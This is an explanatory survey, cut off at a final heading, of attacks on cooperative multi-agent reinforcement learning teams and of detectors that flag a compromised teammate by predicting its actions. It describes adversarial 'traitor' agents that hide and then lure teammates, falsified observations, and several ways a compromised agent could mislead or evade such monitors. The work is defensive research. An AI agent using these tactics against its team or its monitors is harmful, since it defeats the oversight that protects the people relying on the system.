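# Detecting compromised teammates by predicting their actions in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

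## Learned teamwork and the damage one compromised agent can do (2020–2022)

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. An agent is a program that controls one member of a team, such as a drone, a set of traffic lights or a soldier in a computer game. The agents learn to cooperate over many thousands of practice runs rather than following rules written by a programmer, and each develops habits that suit those of its teammates.

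If an attacker takes over one agent in a cooperative team, or feeds it false sensor readings, the whole team can fail because the other agents keep acting in ways that work only with a reliable partner. In one family of defences, teammates use a neural network to predict what an agent would normally do next, and raise an alarm when its actions become too improbable. Research on the danger dates from 2020, and detectors of this kind from 2022. The early studies ran all their tests in simulated games.

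### Training together, acting apart

Researchers usually describe the team's task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, a full description of the environment that includes details such as each unit's position and health. Agent $i$ sees only part of this state, its local observation $o_t^i$, and picks an action $a_t^i$. The agents' actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$, which moves the environment to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ and earns a single reward $R_t = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ for the whole team. The agents try to maximise the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

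A single observation shows only part of the environment, so an agent also uses its history, $\tau_t^i = (o_1^i, a_1^i, \dots, o_t^i)$, which records what it has observed and done so far. For example, the history still includes an enemy that went out of view two steps ago. The agent's policy maps this history to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

There is no reason to withhold information during training in a simulator, so the usual arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history, but each agent's policy must work from its local history alone.

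The best-known algorithm of this type is QMIX. As Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, each agent has its own network, which assigns a value to every action open to the agent. During training a further network, the mixing network, combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team's future reward, $Q_{tot}$. The weights of the mixing network cannot be negative, so the team's estimate never falls when one agent's value $Q_a$ rises:

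$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a.$$

If each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team therefore picks the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. The agents can then act separately, without the mixing network.

The constraint prevents QMIX from exactly representing games in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. For example, two agents might each choose A or B, with the team earning 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A, and 1 if they differ. More importantly, once a QMIX team is deployed, each agent runs its own network and no component compares one agent's behavior with another's, so the system cannot detect an agent that starts to act against the team.

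### StarCraft battles and particle worlds

Most of the work on attack and detection uses two families of simulated tasks. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the larger one, SMAC, which is based on the strategy game StarCraft II. SMAC keeps the game's combat but drops its economy and base-building. A separate agent controls each allied unit, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy army. The team earns reward for damage, kills and victory. The main measure is the win rate, the share of battles won, and running out of time counts as a defeat. Of the 14 scenarios, the one that recurs in this literature is 2s3z, in which two Stalkers and three Zealots (two types of soldier) fight an identical force.

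Each agent can see units within a radius of nine and shoot within a radius of six. For every unit in sight it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type, and for allies also the last action taken. An agent can use that last action to check on a teammate, but only at close range. It cannot tell a teammate that is out of sight from a dead one.

SMAC later turned out to be more predictable than its designers had hoped. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step. On 2s3z, these blind teams did as well as ordinary ones when both learned with MAPPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policies directly and uses a central critic during training. On a harder map, *corridor*, the blind MAPPO team learned nothing. They also found that the wide field of view leaves little hidden, since most of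 the relevant information is available to all the agents. Both findings matter when interpreting detection results. A team that can win by replaying a nearly fixed sequence of moves is easy to predict, so a detector may look better on 2s3z than it would in a less regular setting.

The particle environments are much simpler. Agents and landmarks sit in a flat two-dimensional world, a setting that Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, used to study how agents invent a language. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, turned it into a set of standard tasks:

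- In cooperative navigation, the agents must spread out to cover all the landmarks without colliding.
- In physical deception, they must reach a target landmark while hiding from an adversary which landmark is the target.
- In predator-prey, a group of slower agents hunts a faster one among obstacles.

In Simple Tag, the usual version of predator-prey, three predators chase one prey, and each agent can move in one of four directions or make no move. The predators gain 10 points for each hit and the prey loses 10, according to *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

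Lowe and colleagues also had each agent learn approximations of the other agents' policies, by training a network to predict another agent's actions from that agent's observations. These approximations were meant to help training. On a task with a speaker and a listener, they were imperfect, but the agents succeeded as often as they did with the true policies. Detectors of compromised teammates were later built around the same kind of learned model.

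### One compromised agent

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) presented *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the first study of cooperative teams under attack. They trained a QMIX team on 2s3z and chose one of its two Stalkers as the victim, the team member whose actions the attacker controls. The attacker controlled these actions indirectly, by changing only the victim's observation, a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, so that its unaltered policy chose harmful actions. The changes added up to 8.3 on average over the whole list. The other four agents received correct observations and followed their learned policies.

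The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. For comparison, Lin and colleagues also let the attacker control the victim's actions directly, over 500 games. Direct control reduced the reward by 10.65 points and falsified observations reduced it by 10.62, so tampering only with the victim's inputs did almost as much damage as controlling its actions.

In the comparison runs where the victim acted at random, the team still won only 3.4% of its games. In an even battle of five against five, a useless member hurts the team's chance of winning nearly as much as a hostile one. But the hostile victim behaved differently. It moved away from its team at the start, stayed hidden until the others were almost beaten, then approached the enemy and got itself killed. At times it lured teammates along.

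Two years later Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker direct control of one agent from the outset. This agent, which they called a "traitor", used only its local observations and followed a policy trained to minimise the reward of its teammates, whose policies stayed fixed. They tested it against QMIX and MAPPO teams on 2s3z and 11m, a map with eleven Marines on each side, and ran 32 games per setting.

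| Attack | Team and map | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified observations (Lin and colleagues) | QMIX, 2s3z | 98.9% | 0% | 20 | 9.4 |
| Traitor (Guo and colleagues) | QMIX, 2s3z | 96.88% | 0% | 19.74 | 10.07 |
| Traitor | MAPPO, 2s3z | 100% | 0% | 20.00 | 11.59 |
| Traitor | QMIX, 11m | 100% | 6.25% | 20.00 | 9.88 |
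| Traitor | MAPPO, 11m | 100% | 0% | 20.00 | 10.53 |

The 11m results are more telling because only one of the eleven Marines is compromised. Guo and colleagues point out that ten Marines trained with these methods can beat eleven scripted ones almost every time, so losing one Marine's firepower does not explain the collapse. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the ten-Marine team learned to fight while outnumbered and the eleven-Marine team never had to. But that difference is part of the weakness, since agents trained only with reliable partners have had no chance to learn how to act without one. The 6.25% win rate is two wins in 32 games, too few games to support Guo and colleagues' suggestion that QMIX resists this attack better than MAPPO.

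The traitor behaved much like the 2020 victim. It hung back while the others fought, then walked into enemy fire once they were dead.

Falsified observations did less harm in the tests by Guo and colleagues than in the 2020 tests by Lin and colleagues. QMIX teams won 9.38% of games on 2s3z and none on 11m, but MAPPO teams still won 65.62% and 31.25%. Guo and colleagues' attack only made the agent's best action less likely, whereas Lin and colleagues steered the victim towards particular bad actions. The harm from false observations therefore depends heavily on the attacker's skill. A further test by Guo and colleagues corrupted the reward signal during training, and every team then won no games. Watching teammates would help little against that attack, because a detector trained on the finished team would learn the corrupted behaviour as normal.

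### Why teammates watch actions

Later work calls the two kinds of attack OBS and ACT. In an observation attack (OBS), the attacker falsifies what the victim sees, and the victim's own policy chooses its actions from that false input. In a direct-action attack (ACT), a hostile policy chooses the victim's actions.

One defence is for each agent to check its own observations for signs of tampering, much as detectors for single agents already did. This can work against OBS but not against ACT, which leaves the victim's observations genuine and tampers with its actions as they go out. An attacker with full control of an agent could presumably also switch off any alarm the agent runs on itself.

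A teammate can see the victim's actions, but not its observations or the inside of its network. In the Dec-POMDP, the next state and the reward depend on the agents only through their joint action. An attack on a single agent, including one that falsifies its observations, can therefore hurt the team only if it changes that agent's actions at some point. This means one detector that monitors actions can be used against both OBS and ACT. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) bases its detector on this argument.

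A detector that predicts teammates' actions can react only after the victim has begun to misbehave. It also does not show whether the fault lies in the victim's sensors or its controls, which whoever repairs the agent would want to know. The observing teammate has only a partial view, so it cannot see the actions of a victim outside its sight radius. In SMAC, both the 2020 victim and the 2022 traitor kept away from the fighting, which could take them out of view.

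In a short discussion of defences in 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed that each agent estimate the other agents' action values or reward function and use the estimates to identify malicious teammates. They did not build or test such a system. Detectors based on predicted actions followed in 2022, with a central observer, and in 2023, with teammates that predict one another.

Their other proposal was to treat every agent as a possible adversary during training, so that the team learns to cope with a compromised member. Kazari and colleagues accept that training against attacks can reduce the damage, but object that it relies on a known model of the attack and leaves the team unaware that anything is wrong. A team that knows which member is compromised can remove it or change tactics in time.

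### Measuring a detector

A detector can go wrong in two ways: it can miss an attack, or it can raise an alarm when there is none. Suppose that it gives each episode (one complete run of the task) a suspicion score, and that ten episodes come out as follows:

- four attacked episodes: 90, 80, 60, 30
- six normal episodes: 70, 40, 25, 20, 15, 10

With the threshold at 35, every episode that scores higher sets off the alarm. It goes off for three attacked episodes, which are true positives, and two normal ones, which are false positives.

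Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of attacked episodes that the detector catches, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of normal episodes that set off an alarm, here 2 of 6, or 33%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here $2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) \approx 0.67$.

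Raising the threshold to 75 makes the detector miss two of the four attacks but removes all false alarms. Recall drops to 50% and precision rises to 100%, while F1 is again 0.67. A detector that raises false alarms and one that misses attacks can therefore have the same F1 score, so a user who cares more about one kind of error needs to see precision and recall separately.

AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked episode scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The example contains $4 \times 6 = 24$ pairs of one attacked and one normal episode. The attacked episode has the higher score in 21 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.875. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one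 gets 1.

Unlike the other rates, precision also depends on how common attacks are. In the example, four episodes in ten are under attack. If only one in a hundred were, the same detector at the threshold of 35 would still catch 75% of attacks and raise false alarms in a third of normal episodes, but only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. Studies also differ in what they count. Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, in *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report precision and recall over individual data points, whereas Kazari and colleagues count whole episodes, so a recall of 90% in one paper does not mean the same thing as a true positive rate of 90% in the other.

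## The 2022 detector with a central observer

In 2022 Lischke and colleagues built a detector in which a single program, the central observer, collects the states and actions of all the agents and checks at each time step whether the team is behaving normally. No team member could collect this information from its own local observation. The observer first runs a classifier trained on examples of attacks. It then runs one predictor per agent, a network that learns what the agent would normally do next.

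### A classifier followed by predictors

Both parts are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory, using learned gates to control what it adds, keeps and discards. This suits the task because whether an action is normal often depends on what happened several steps earlier.

Write $m$ for the agent under observation and $-m$ for its teammates. The predictor for agent $m$ takes the last $h$ actions of that agent, the last $h$ actions of its teammates and the last $h$ states, and predicts the agent's next actions:

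$$(\hat a^m_t, \dots, \hat a^m_{t+h}) = \omega^m\big([a^m_{t-h}, \dots, a^m_{t-1}],\ [a^{-m}_{t-h}, \dots, a^{-m}_{t-1}],\ [s_{t-h}, \dots, s_{t-1}]\big)$$

This follows the description Lischke and colleagues give in words. Their formula also lists step $t$ among the inputs, which would give the network the action it has to predict.

At each time step the detector works as follows:

1. The classifier receives the states and actions of all agents for the current step and the three before it, and labels the step normal or anomalous. A human investigates every step that it labels anomalous.
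2. The remaining steps go to the predictors. Each one gives a probability for every action open to its agent.
3. The detector looks up the probability of the action that each agent really took. The step counts as normal only if all of these probabilities exceed a fixed minimum.

Lischke and colleagues trained the classifier on data in which about half the steps came from attacks, whereas a predictor can be trained on records of normal play alone.

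Computer security has long distinguished these two ways of finding intruders. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes signature detection, which looks for the patterns of known attacks, and anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect. Anomaly detection can in principle catch new attacks, which signature detection has difficulty with. The classifier is close to signature detection, and the predictors are a form of anomaly detection.

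The combined detector raises an alarm when either part does, so it catches everything the classifier alone would catch. It also keeps all of the classifier's false alarms and adds those of the predictors. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of attacked steps and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and the predictors catch half of the remaining attacked steps and wrongly flag 5% of the remaining normal ones. Together they catch 90% of attacked steps and wrongly flag almost 10% of normal ones.

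### The minimum probability

Lischke and colleagues set the minimum by hand, at 0.10 in the particle environments, where an agent has 5 possible actions, and at 0.05 in StarCraft, where it has 9. They seem to have based these values on chance. A predictor with no information would give each action a probability of 0.20 in the particle environments and about 0.11 in StarCraft, so the minimum is half of chance in the particle environments and slightly less than half in StarCraft.

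Suppose a predictor gives an agent's five actions the probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. The detector accepts the first three and raises an alarm at the other two. If the probabilities are accurate, an uncompromised agent will still take one of those two actions 8% of the time. This false alarm rate changes from step to step. It can approach 40% when one action is likely and the others all fall just below the minimum, since four actions at nearly 0.10 or eight at nearly 0.05 add up to nearly 0.40. When the predictor gives all five actions 0.20, no action can raise an alarm.

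The rule also requires every agent to pass at every step, so small error rates add up. If each agent's normal action falls below the minimum 2% of the time, independently of the others, the detector flags about 6% of normal steps for a team of three and 20% for a team of eleven. The team of three would trigger at least one false alarm in 78% of 25-step episodes. Averaging over time could smooth out these isolated unlikely actions, but the rule does not do this.

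The rule also ignores how confident the predictor was. An action with a probability of 0.12 is unremarkable if the most likely action had 0.30 and rather suspicious if it had 0.85, but the detector accepts it in both cases. The 2023 detector of Kazari and colleagues corrects for this by dividing the action's probability by that of the most likely action.

### Two accounts of the threshold

Lischke and colleagues also describe the alarm in a second way, which does not fit with the minimum probability. In this version the detector subtracts the predicted actions from the observed ones to get an error vector $e$, and raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. They measure the error by its Mahalanobis distance,

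$$D(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the errors. The distance is large when an error is unusual compared with the normal spread of errors. The algorithm learns the threshold from the training data by choosing the value with the highest F1 score.

This version resembles the method in *Long Short Term Memory Networks for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, by Malhotra, Vig and colleagues, which detects anomalies in machine sensor readings and similar measurements. Lischke and colleagues summarise that paper in their review of earlier work. Malhotra and colleagues trained an LSTM on normal data only, fitted a Gaussian distribution to its prediction errors on further normal data, and raised an alarm when the likelihood of a new error fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold using labelled anomalies.

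The two accounts disagree about what the detector measures and where the threshold comes from. Under the minimum-probability rule, the detector raises an alarm when a probability falls below a threshold set by hand, while under the error rule it does so when a distance exceeds a threshold learned from labelled attacks. Lischke and colleagues use $\alpha$ for both thresholds and call the error threshold "predefined" in the text, though their algorithm learns it.

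The error rule is hard to apply to these games. Malhotra and colleagues predicted quantities such as temperature, where subtracting the prediction from the measurement makes sense. In StarCraft an action is a choice from a list, so the difference between action 3 and action 1 means nothing unless the actions are first recoded as vectors. Lischke and colleagues do not describe doing this. Since they write that they used 0.10 in the particle environments, the minimum-probability rule probably produced the results.

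The choice of F1 is a further departure from the older method. The general score is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. F1 weighs the two equally. Malhotra and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which gives much more weight to precision. Their reason was that a stretch of data labelled anomalous usually contains many normal points, so a detector needs to flag only some of it. On power-demand data their detector had a precision of 94% and a recall of 17%. That is an excellent result by $F_{0.1}$, at 0.90, and a poor one by F1, at 0.29.

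### The tests

Lischke and colleagues tested the detector on three tasks. Cooperative navigation had three agents and three landmarks, and physical deception had two cooperating agents, one adversary and two landmarks. In both, the agents learned with MADDPG, Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, which trains each agent's policy using a critic network that receives all the agents' observations. The third task was the StarCraft map 3m, where three Marines trained with QMIX fight three scripted ones and the attacker controls one of the trained Marines.

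The researchers cite the 2020 attack by Lin and colleagues, which falsifies the victim's observations, but they replaced the victim's actions directly. Their attacker looks for actions that change the teammates' behaviour as much as possible. The same six researchers studied such attacks on the same three tasks in a companion paper, *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues). There, a white-box attacker knows the reward function, the agents' policies and how the environment responds to actions, while a black-box attacker has to approximate these by watching the team play. The attack rate is the share of time steps at which the attacker changes the victim's action.

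Liu and colleagues found that even an attack rate of 25% cut the StarCraft team's win rate from 95.5% to between 18% and 32% in the white-box setting, depending on the attacker's strategy. In cooperative navigation, it reduced the average number of covered landmarks from 1.61 to between 1.01 and 1.31.

Lischke and colleagues report precision and recall at four attack rates. Each cell gives precision first and recall second:

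| Task | Attacker | Attack rate 25% | Attack rate 50% | Attack rate 75% | Attack rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | White box | 37% / 83% | 88% / 92.5% | 88% / 94% | 91% / 96% |
| Cooperative navigation | Black box | 37% / 91% | 64% / 95% | 81% / 95% | 100% / 97% |
| Physical deception | White box | 28% / 85% | 92% / 92% | 87% / 93% | 84% / 92% |
| Physical deception | Black box | 32% / 95% | 60% / 97% | 81% / 98% | 100% / 96% |
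| StarCraft, 3m | White box | 39% / 91% | 96% / 99% | 92% / 99% | 90% / 98.5% |
| StarCraft, 3m | Black box | 71% / 90% | 61% / 99% | 82% / 85% | 77% / 90% |

The detector's recall is high throughout, though slightly lower than the paper's summary suggests. Lischke and colleagues write that it finds at least 90% of attacks at an attack rate of 25%, but in the white-box setting it found 83% and 85% in the two particle environments. They also mention some attacks that went undetected only 0.1% of the time, but the best recall in their results is 99%, which leaves 1% undetected.

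Lischke and colleagues compared the combined detector with five others: a four-layer neural network, a random forest, a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and the LSTM classifier on its own. The combined detector had the highest recall, with an average lead of about 7% in StarCraft. Its lead over the LSTM classifier partly follows from its design, because adding a second source of alarms cannot lower recall. The other four were at a disadvantage because they received only the current time step. Lischke and colleagues report precision only for the combined detector, so readers cannot tell how many extra false alarms came with the higher recall.

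They did not test the predictors without the classifier either. This is the most serious gap for anyone interested in detection by predicted actions, because the classifier may account for most of the detector's performance.

### Precision when attacks are rare

In the white-box setting, precision fell from 88–96% at an attack rate of 50% to 28–39% at 25%. At the lower rate, about six of every ten alarms in StarCraft were false. Lischke and colleagues expected low precision here because they trained the model on an even mix of normal and attacked data and tested it on uneven mixes.

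Their explanation can account for only part of the drop. Precision depends on recall $r$, on the false positive rate $f$ (counted here over time steps) and on the share $\pi$ of test data that comes from attacks:

$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot r \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

If the share of attacked data equals the attack rate, the white-box results in StarCraft imply a false positive rate of 4% at an attack rate of 50%, and of 47% at a rate of 25%. It is hard to see why a less active attacker would make the detector misjudge normal steps ten times as often. With a false positive rate of 4%, precision at the lower attack rate should have been about 88%, but it was 39%, which would fit a test set in which only about 3% of the data came from attacks. The gap is probably not due to the victim's normal steps looking odd after an attacked one,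 because this should have caused more false alarms at a rate of 50%, where more of the normal steps follow an attacked one.

The results at an attack rate of 100% also leave the false positive rate uncertain. If the attacker changes the victim's action at every step, an attacked episode contains no normal steps, and every alarm in it is correct. Yet white-box precision was only 84% to 91%, so the test sets must have included normal data, perhaps from unattacked episodes or perhaps because the actions of the victim's teammates counted as separate data points. Lischke and colleagues do not give the share of normal data. In physical deception, the false positive rate would be about 18% if the test set held as much normal as attacked data, and about 2% if it held ten times as much. Without knowing the share, one cannot compare the detector with later ones that report false positive rates.

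At the lowest attack rate, the detector may have been little better than an alarm that went off at every step. If a quarter of the data in physical deception came from attacks, such an alarm would have had 25% precision and 100% recall. The detector had 28% precision and 85% recall in the white-box setting.

Real attacks would be far rarer than those in these tests, which would lower precision further. Even with the favourable estimate of a 4% false positive rate, the detector would raise about 3,500 false alarms a day for a team that took one step per second. Axelsson analysed the same problem for a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. False alarms are a particular problem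 for a design that sends its classifier's alarms to a human. Axelsson cites studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Lischke and colleagues argue that recall matters most because a missed attack is so dangerous. But they measure recall per time step, and a team needs to notice an attack only once. If an attacker changes the victim's action at five steps of an episode, a detector that catches each change independently with 50% probability would miss all five only 3% of the time. Their detector could therefore have given up a good deal of recall to reduce false alarms, as Malhotra and colleagues deliberately did.

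### The costs of a central observer

To train the classifier, a defender needs labelled recordings of attacks, in about the same quantity as recordings of normal play. These are easy to produce in a simulator, where the defender can attack their own team. But the classifier learns the attacks it is shown, and the tests used the same kind of attack for training and evaluation. The predictors would have to catch an attacker who used another strategy, and their performance without the classifier is unknown.

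The central observer also needs continuous data from every agent, so it reintroduces the communication that decentralised execution avoids. Kazari and colleagues objected in 2023 that collecting data from all agents takes a lot of resources, and Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that in many applications the agents' observations are private. The 2025 paper lists the detector of Lischke and colleagues among the decentralised ones, even though every part of it takes the states and actions of the whole team as input.

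The detector also has a security problem. Lischke and colleagues define the state as all the agents' observations. If the central observer gets these from the agents, an attacker who falsifies the victim's observation also falsifies the detector's input. The predictor would then expect the action that suits the false observation, and the victim would take that action. An attacker in full control of an agent could also send false reports to mislead the detector. The tests covered only attacks on actions, so they do not show how much false observations would weaken the detector.

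In return, the central observer has more information than any teammate. It can still see a victim that hides from its team, as the StarCraft victims of 2020 and 2022 did. It also needs only one predictor per agent, or 10 for a team of ten, whereas giving every agent its own predictor for each teammate would take 90.

More information can also make the predictions more accurate. For example, an agent may go left or right around an obstacle depending on something only it can see. A teammate can at best predict that both directions are likely, so it would accept either one from a compromised agent. An observer with access to the agent's observation could tell which direction to expect. Kazari and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that a centralised approach could work better when an agent's likely actions fall into several separate groups like this.

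## The 2023 detector in which teammates predict one another

In 2023 Kazari and colleagues published a detector that works without a central observer. Each agent uses its own local observations to predict its teammates' actions, with a separate predictor for each teammate. When a teammate acts, the agent converts the probability its predictor gave that action into a score. The predictors learn only from normal play, so a defender needs no recordings of attacks.

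Teammates can also watch one another in teams whose behaviour programmers write by hand. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011) describes a simulated mission in which three helicopter pilots flew to a meeting point. Two should have landed there while the third scouted ahead, but a sensor failure kept one of the two from recognising the point, so it flew on with the scout. None of the agents noticed, because each took the absence of messages to mean that all was well. People watching such failures usually spotted them quickly.

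Kaminka and Tambe had agents infer their teammates' plans from visible behaviour and check that the plans agreed. They proved that a simple version run by the team members catches every disagreement without false alarms, even if the members watch only a few key teammates. A central monitor had to watch everybody and still had to accept either missed failures or false alarms. The proof relies on agents being able to match their teammates' behaviour to a library of hand-written plans. A team trained by reinforcement learning has no such library, since its members' habits are stored only in the weights of their networks. Kazari and colleagues' predictors learn these habits from practice games instead.

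### One predictor for each teammate

An observer $i$ watches a teammate $j$. The detector uses the sequence $o_1^i, a_1^j, o_2^i, a_2^j, \dots, o_t^i, a_t^j$ of the observer's own observations and the teammate's actions.

The predictor $\phi^{ij}$ turns the observer's history $\tau_t^i$ into a probability $p_t^{ij}(a)$ for each action $a$ open to the teammate. At each time step:

1. The network receives the newest entry in the observer's history.
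2. A layer called a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, combines this entry with a memory of earlier steps. The memory holds 64 numbers for the StarCraft map 2s3z and 128 for the other tasks.
3. An output layer produces a number $x_a$ for each action, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1: $p(a) = e^{x_a} / \sum_b e^{x_b}$.

Kazari and colleagues train the predictors as classifiers, with the observer's history as the input and the teammate's action as the correct label. They first trained the team and froze its policies, then trained the predictors for 20,000 episodes of normal play. The abstract describes this training as happening "during cooperative learning", but the method requires fixed policies, because otherwise the predictors would be learning behavior that was still changing. If the agents keep learning after deployment,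 the predictors become outdated and harmless new behavior may set off alarms.

Because the predictors train without the attack data that Lischke and colleagues needed, an attack can put the whole team in situations that were absent from training. For example, when a compromised Stalker hides, its four teammates have to fight five enemies and may behave in ways that look odd to one another.

The 2023 tests probably could not reveal this problem. Kazari and colleagues chose one victim per task, had the other agents watch for the attack, and mention only one predictor per agent, which suggests that each observer watched only the chosen victim. If so, the tests measured false alarms in games without an attack, but not how often observers blamed the wrong teammate during an attack. The tests also counted alarms only from agents that the attacker did not control. In a real team, nobody knows in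 advance which agents those are, and a compromised agent could accuse the others.

The observer must also know what its teammate did. In their 2025 paper, Kazari and colleagues call an agent an "observable neighbour" if the observer has access to its sequence of actions. The observations need not include these actions if the observer can infer them. For instance, a drone that can see where its teammate is can work out how the teammate moved. Kazari and colleagues assume that each observer always has the same observable neighbours, and that every agent is the observable neighbour of at least one other.

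StarCraft does not guarantee either condition. In Samvelyan and colleagues' environment, an agent sees only the last actions of allies in sight, so it learns of an action one step late, or never if the teammate is too far away. The 2023 score includes a term for every time step and has no rule for steps when the teammate is out of sight. An experimenter can get the missing actions from the simulator's records, but a deployed agent could not.

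### The number of predictors

Each agent in a team of $N$ keeps $N-1$ predictors, so the team needs $N(N-1)$ in total, which is 20 for the five agents on 2s3z and 9,900 for a team of 100. Each agent's load grows only linearly with team size, but an agent in the team of 100 would still have to run 99 networks at every step.

One solution is to share predictors. In their 2025 paper, Kazari and colleagues also trained a single predictor for each watched agent and gave copies to all its observers, which reduces the number of predictors to $N$. This works only if the agents' observations have the same size and a similar layout, since the same network has to process all of them.

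*ToMCAT* (2025) describes a single network that covers every pair of agents. It takes the observer's profile and view as input and outputs a probability distribution over each teammate's next action. It also updates an estimate of each teammate's character from that teammate's recent behaviour. This helps an agent adapt to an unfamiliar partner but could weaken a detector. If a compromised teammate behaved badly for long enough, the estimate could come to include the bad behaviour, and the network would then predict it accurately instead of flagging it as abnormal.

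The team could also watch fewer agents, as Kaminka and Tambe did, but an attacker who knew the arrangement would choose a victim that nobody watched. Every agent therefore needs at least one observer. Having only one is still risky, because the victim may move out of its sight or the attacker may control the observer.

### The normality score

The detector has to judge whether a series of actions fits a series of predictions. Standard statistical tests, such as Pearson's chi-square test, compare many results with one fixed distribution, as when someone rolls a die 600 times to find out whether it is fair. Here the distribution changes at every step, so the observer gets only one roll of each die. Kazari and colleagues therefore turn each step into a number that they can compare across steps, the normality score:

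$$z_t^{ij} = \ln \frac{p_t^{ij}(a_t^j)}{\max_a p_t^{ij}(a)}$$

The numerator is the predicted probability of the action the teammate took, and the denominator is the predicted probability of the most likely action. The score is 0 if the teammate took the most likely action and negative otherwise. The detector averages the score over recent steps and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

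Suppose a teammate has five possible actions, and the predictor gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02:

| Action | Predicted probability | Logarithm of the probability | Normality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.25 |
| C | 0.05 | −3.00 | −2.64 |
| D | 0.03 | −3.51 | −3.15 |
| E | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.56 |

Action C, for example, scores $\ln(0.05/0.70) \approx -2.64$.

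Dividing by the highest probability adjusts the score for the predictor's confidence. If the predictor is completely uncertain, it gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.20. The logarithm alone would then be −1.61 for every action, the same as for action B in the table, although no action would be unusual. With the division, every action scores 0. An action with a probability of 0.12, which always passed the fixed minimum of Lischke and colleagues, scores −0.92 if the most likely action had a probability of 0.30 and −1.96 if it had 0.85.

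### Why a normal agent's score changes with the situation

A normal agent sometimes takes unlikely actions too, so its average score is below 0. If the predicted probabilities $p(a)$ are accurate, the expected score is

$$E[z] = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{\max_b p(b)}$$

For the probabilities in the table, this is

$$0.20 \times (-1.25) + 0.05 \times (-2.64) + 0.03 \times (-3.15) + 0.02 \times (-3.56) \approx -0.55.$$

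The expected score is 0 when all five actions are equally likely, and also when the predictor is certain of one action and correct. The lowest expected score for a normal agent with five actions is about −0.72, which occurs when one action has a probability of about 0.58 and the other four are equally likely. With ten actions, the lowest is about −1.10.

The division therefore removes only part of the effect of confidence. It sets the score of the most likely action to 0 in every situation, but a normal agent's average score still rises and falls during the game, so it is hard to find one threshold that suits every situation. If an attacker made the victim act at random, the victim would average −2.12 in the situation in the table, far below a normal agent's −0.55. When the predictor assigns all actions equal probability, both average 0, so the score does not distinguish them.

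Kazari and colleagues encountered this problem in the predator-prey game Simple Tag, where the agents' first few moves are almost random, so scores start near 0 with or without an attack. An observer can calculate the expected score at each step from the predicted probabilities, and could subtract it to correct for the changing average. The 2023 detector does not do this, but the 2025 version for continuous actions uses a score whose expected value stays constant.

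The score also cannot detect a teammate that is too predictable. If the probabilities in the table applied at 20 steps in a row, a normal agent would choose action A every time with probability only $0.70^{20}$, or about 0.0008. A compromised agent that did this would get the highest possible score, 0, and the 2023 detector raises an alarm only when the score is low. This matters in tasks where the team depends on an agent varying its behaviour, such as a guard changing its route.

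### What an observer cannot know

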